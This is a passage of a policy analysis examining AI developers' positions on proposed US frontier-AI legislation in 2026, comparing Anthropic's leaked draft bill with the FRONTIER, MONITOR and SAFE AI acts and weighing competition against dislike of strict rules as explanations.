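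Democrats were also due to take control of Congress in January 2027, and calls for new restrictions were growing. A developer that expects a law has a good reason to help write it. Amodei was asking for a law, whereas a firm in the models of voluntary agreements offers something to prevent one. But in both cases the prospect of stricter rules makes the firm offer more.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, thought the plans mostly served the companies. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. He argued that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could agree among themselves not to create it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks accused them of wanting a waiver from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and an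 approval process that would replace product liability. After Amodei's second essay, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb fixed costs that smaller ones can't.

Sacks is right that fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. A $10 million audit would be ruinous for a firm with $20 million in sales but would barely affect one with $40 billion. But that applies to only part of Amodei's proposal. A wait before using a new model for research would most burden the firms with the best models and the largest research programmes. Lawmakers could also exempt small developers, as California and New York did.

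The charge about liability doesn't fit Amodei's second essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that regulation "should not weaken" existing tort liability, and that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a developer from being sued.

The antitrust charge is harder to assess, because a developer would need an antitrust waiver or a law allowing it to coordinate whether it sincerely wanted a joint slowdown or wanted a cartel. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law even if their motive is safety. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

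Karpf (2026) made a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares when Amodei first called for a slower pace. The leader has the most to gain from freezing everyone's position. That could explain Anthropic's enthusiasm, but Altman and Musk also supported the September proposal, even though they were behind Anthropic. They may have expected to catch up during a slowdown, been sincere, or thought they risked little by agreeing because no law would follow soon. VandeHei and Allen noted that there was still no new law eleven weeks later.

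Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A single day's price is weak evidence, particularly for a company that had been public for less than two weeks, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders would have punished Anthropic for slowing down.

### What Anthropic drafted

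A draft bill is more informative than a speech because whoever writes it must specify who can stop a model and on what grounds. Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October, between Amodei's two essays.

The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. The department would then have had to petition a federal court. Hashim adds that the court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider the harm that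 blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from failing to block the model.

By then Congress already had the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its sponsors. The bill would have required audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan later revised it, and the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals appeared at the start of December.

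| | Anthropic's draft, October | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent evaluators, who certify themselves | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Power to block a model | Only a federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce secretary can block a release |
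| New liability for developers | None reported | None reported | None reported | For unintended actions that models take against third parties |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides them | Leaves stronger ones in force | Leaves stronger ones in force | Leaves stronger ones in force |

One of the clearest differences is that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required evaluators to meet standards and hold licences. Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators and didn't allow the Commerce Department to set any later. It would have let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

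The comparison on state law needs a caveat because legislators changed their proposals. An early draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In October Hashim thought Anthropic's draft treated state laws mostly as the FRONTIER Act did at the time. The main exception was that Anthropic's draft also stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. So Anthropic was asking for somewhat more protection from the states than the leading bill offered, and legislators later dropped most of the state-law provisions the two shared.

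Anthropic's draft had some strict parts. Hashim thought it was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, and it addressed models that escape containment and the automation of AI research. It was weakest on what the government could do to a developer whose model looked dangerous.

The company's experience in June probably explains much of this. The Commerce Department took the company's best product off the market with a letter, and the company then asked for a fair and transparent process set out in law, which a court hearing would provide. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's harsher reading, that Anthropic feared rules against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

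Fear of a hostile administration is a less convincing reason to let evaluators certify themselves. A hostile department might conceivably license only evaluators that disliked Anthropic, but Congress could limit that risk without abandoning standards. Anthropic probably also wanted cheaper and more flexible audits, which is an ordinary objection to strictness.

After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training, a power his company's draft had not included. Either Anthropic had quickly changed its position under pressure, or it was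 willing to concede more in an essay than in a bill. A revised draft would help show which explanation is right.

### Where developers stand on the three bills

Amodei's principles are closest to the SAFE AI Act. Both include evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. They may differ on liability. Amodei wants developers to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act as making developers liable for their models' unintended actions, which sounds broader because even a careful developer's model could do something unintended.

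OpenAI's stated preferences fit the bills less well. Its June plan would have stopped states from making their own rules, and none of the three bills does that. Its November proposal depends on shared capability thresholds, which the SAFE AI Act might accommodate because it would let CAISI set limits on capability growth. OpenAI had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, so it doesn't oppose every stricter rule. But OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are not known to have endorsed or opposed any of the three bills in their current form.

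Their silence isn't surprising, because two of the three proposals were only days old, but it means that most of the evidence for developers' support in late 2026 consists of essays, posts and interviews. OpenAI's record is a reason to be cautious about such statements. It asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, then opposed the milder SB 1047 in 2024.

### Whether symmetric rules explain the pattern

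If developers care mainly about falling behind, they should drop promises that bind only themselves and ask for rules that also bind their rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI have done roughly this. Anthropic gave up a unilateral promise, citing its competitors. OpenAI added an exception related to competitors to its framework, and later said that shared rules were necessary to keep careful developers from being left behind.

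Amodei suggested that everyone wait 60 to 90 days, but announced that Anthropic would wait only 14 days on its own, as an experiment it might extend. The two measures are nearly the same, and the main difference is whether rivals have to wait too.

The earlier invented example shows how large a gap competition could justify. It assumed that four-fifths of the cost of delay was business lost to rivals. Under a common rule each day of waiting would then cost a developer only a fifth as much, so a developer willing to bear the cost of 14 days alone could accept

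14 × 5 = 70 days

under a rule for everyone at the same total cost. The result falls within Amodei's range only by chance, because the four-fifths was made up. But it shows that a developer can consistently ask for a much longer wait in law than it will adopt by itself. Sacks's advice to slow down first and ask for nothing ignores this difference in cost.

The gap may instead reflect the difference between recommending a wait and adopting one. A developer that adopts a 14-day wait bears the burden immediately, but one that recommends a 90-day wait in an essay bears none until Congress acts. A developer that disliked any delay but wanted to look responsible would also announce a short wait and recommend a long one.

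Whether a demand also binds competitors doesn't explain some important cases either. SB 1047 and SB 53 applied to every large developer that did business in California, and OpenAI opposed both. The EU's AI Act binds all providers in its market, but Meta still refused to sign the Code. Conversely, Anthropic went ahead with its six-week delay and OpenAI with its September pause, although neither bound any other developer. Competition may have shortened those pauses, but it didn't prevent them.

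The most plausible account combines several causes. Competition explains why developers dropped some unilateral promises and sought common rules instead. The June restrictions, the summer's incidents and the change in Congress explain when their leaders spoke up. Strictness explains very little of the timing, since support grew as demands rose. It matters more in the details of Anthropic's draft, where the company resisted some of the provisions that would have bound it most tightly, even though they would have bound its rivals too.

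How developers lobby over the three bills could distinguish between these explanations. A developer worried mainly about rivals would likely press Congress to cover more firms, such as foreign developers that sell in the United States or companies that publish their models' weights, and care less about the length of a waiting period. A developer that dislikes strictness would likely try to shorten the wait, narrow the grounds for blocking a model or loosen the audits, even if every competitor faced the same terms. Most firms will probably do some of both, so the useful evidence is which requested changes they give up first in negotiations.

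Conditional promises would be another way to test whether competition explains a developer's reluctance. A developer could publicly commit to a 60-day wait that begins once its main rivals accept the same terms, with outside evaluators checking all of them. If the rivals refused, the developer would not have to wait. A developer that had legal clearance for such an agreement and still declined to make it would have trouble attributing its refusal to competition.

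If the SAFE AI Act passed, it could provide a third test, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. During that time, every large American developer would know that its rivals would soon face the same limits. If developers mainly worry about falling behind, several of them should be willing to start early together. If they waited until the deadline and spent the 18 months trying to weaken the rules, dislike of strictness would seem the better explanation.
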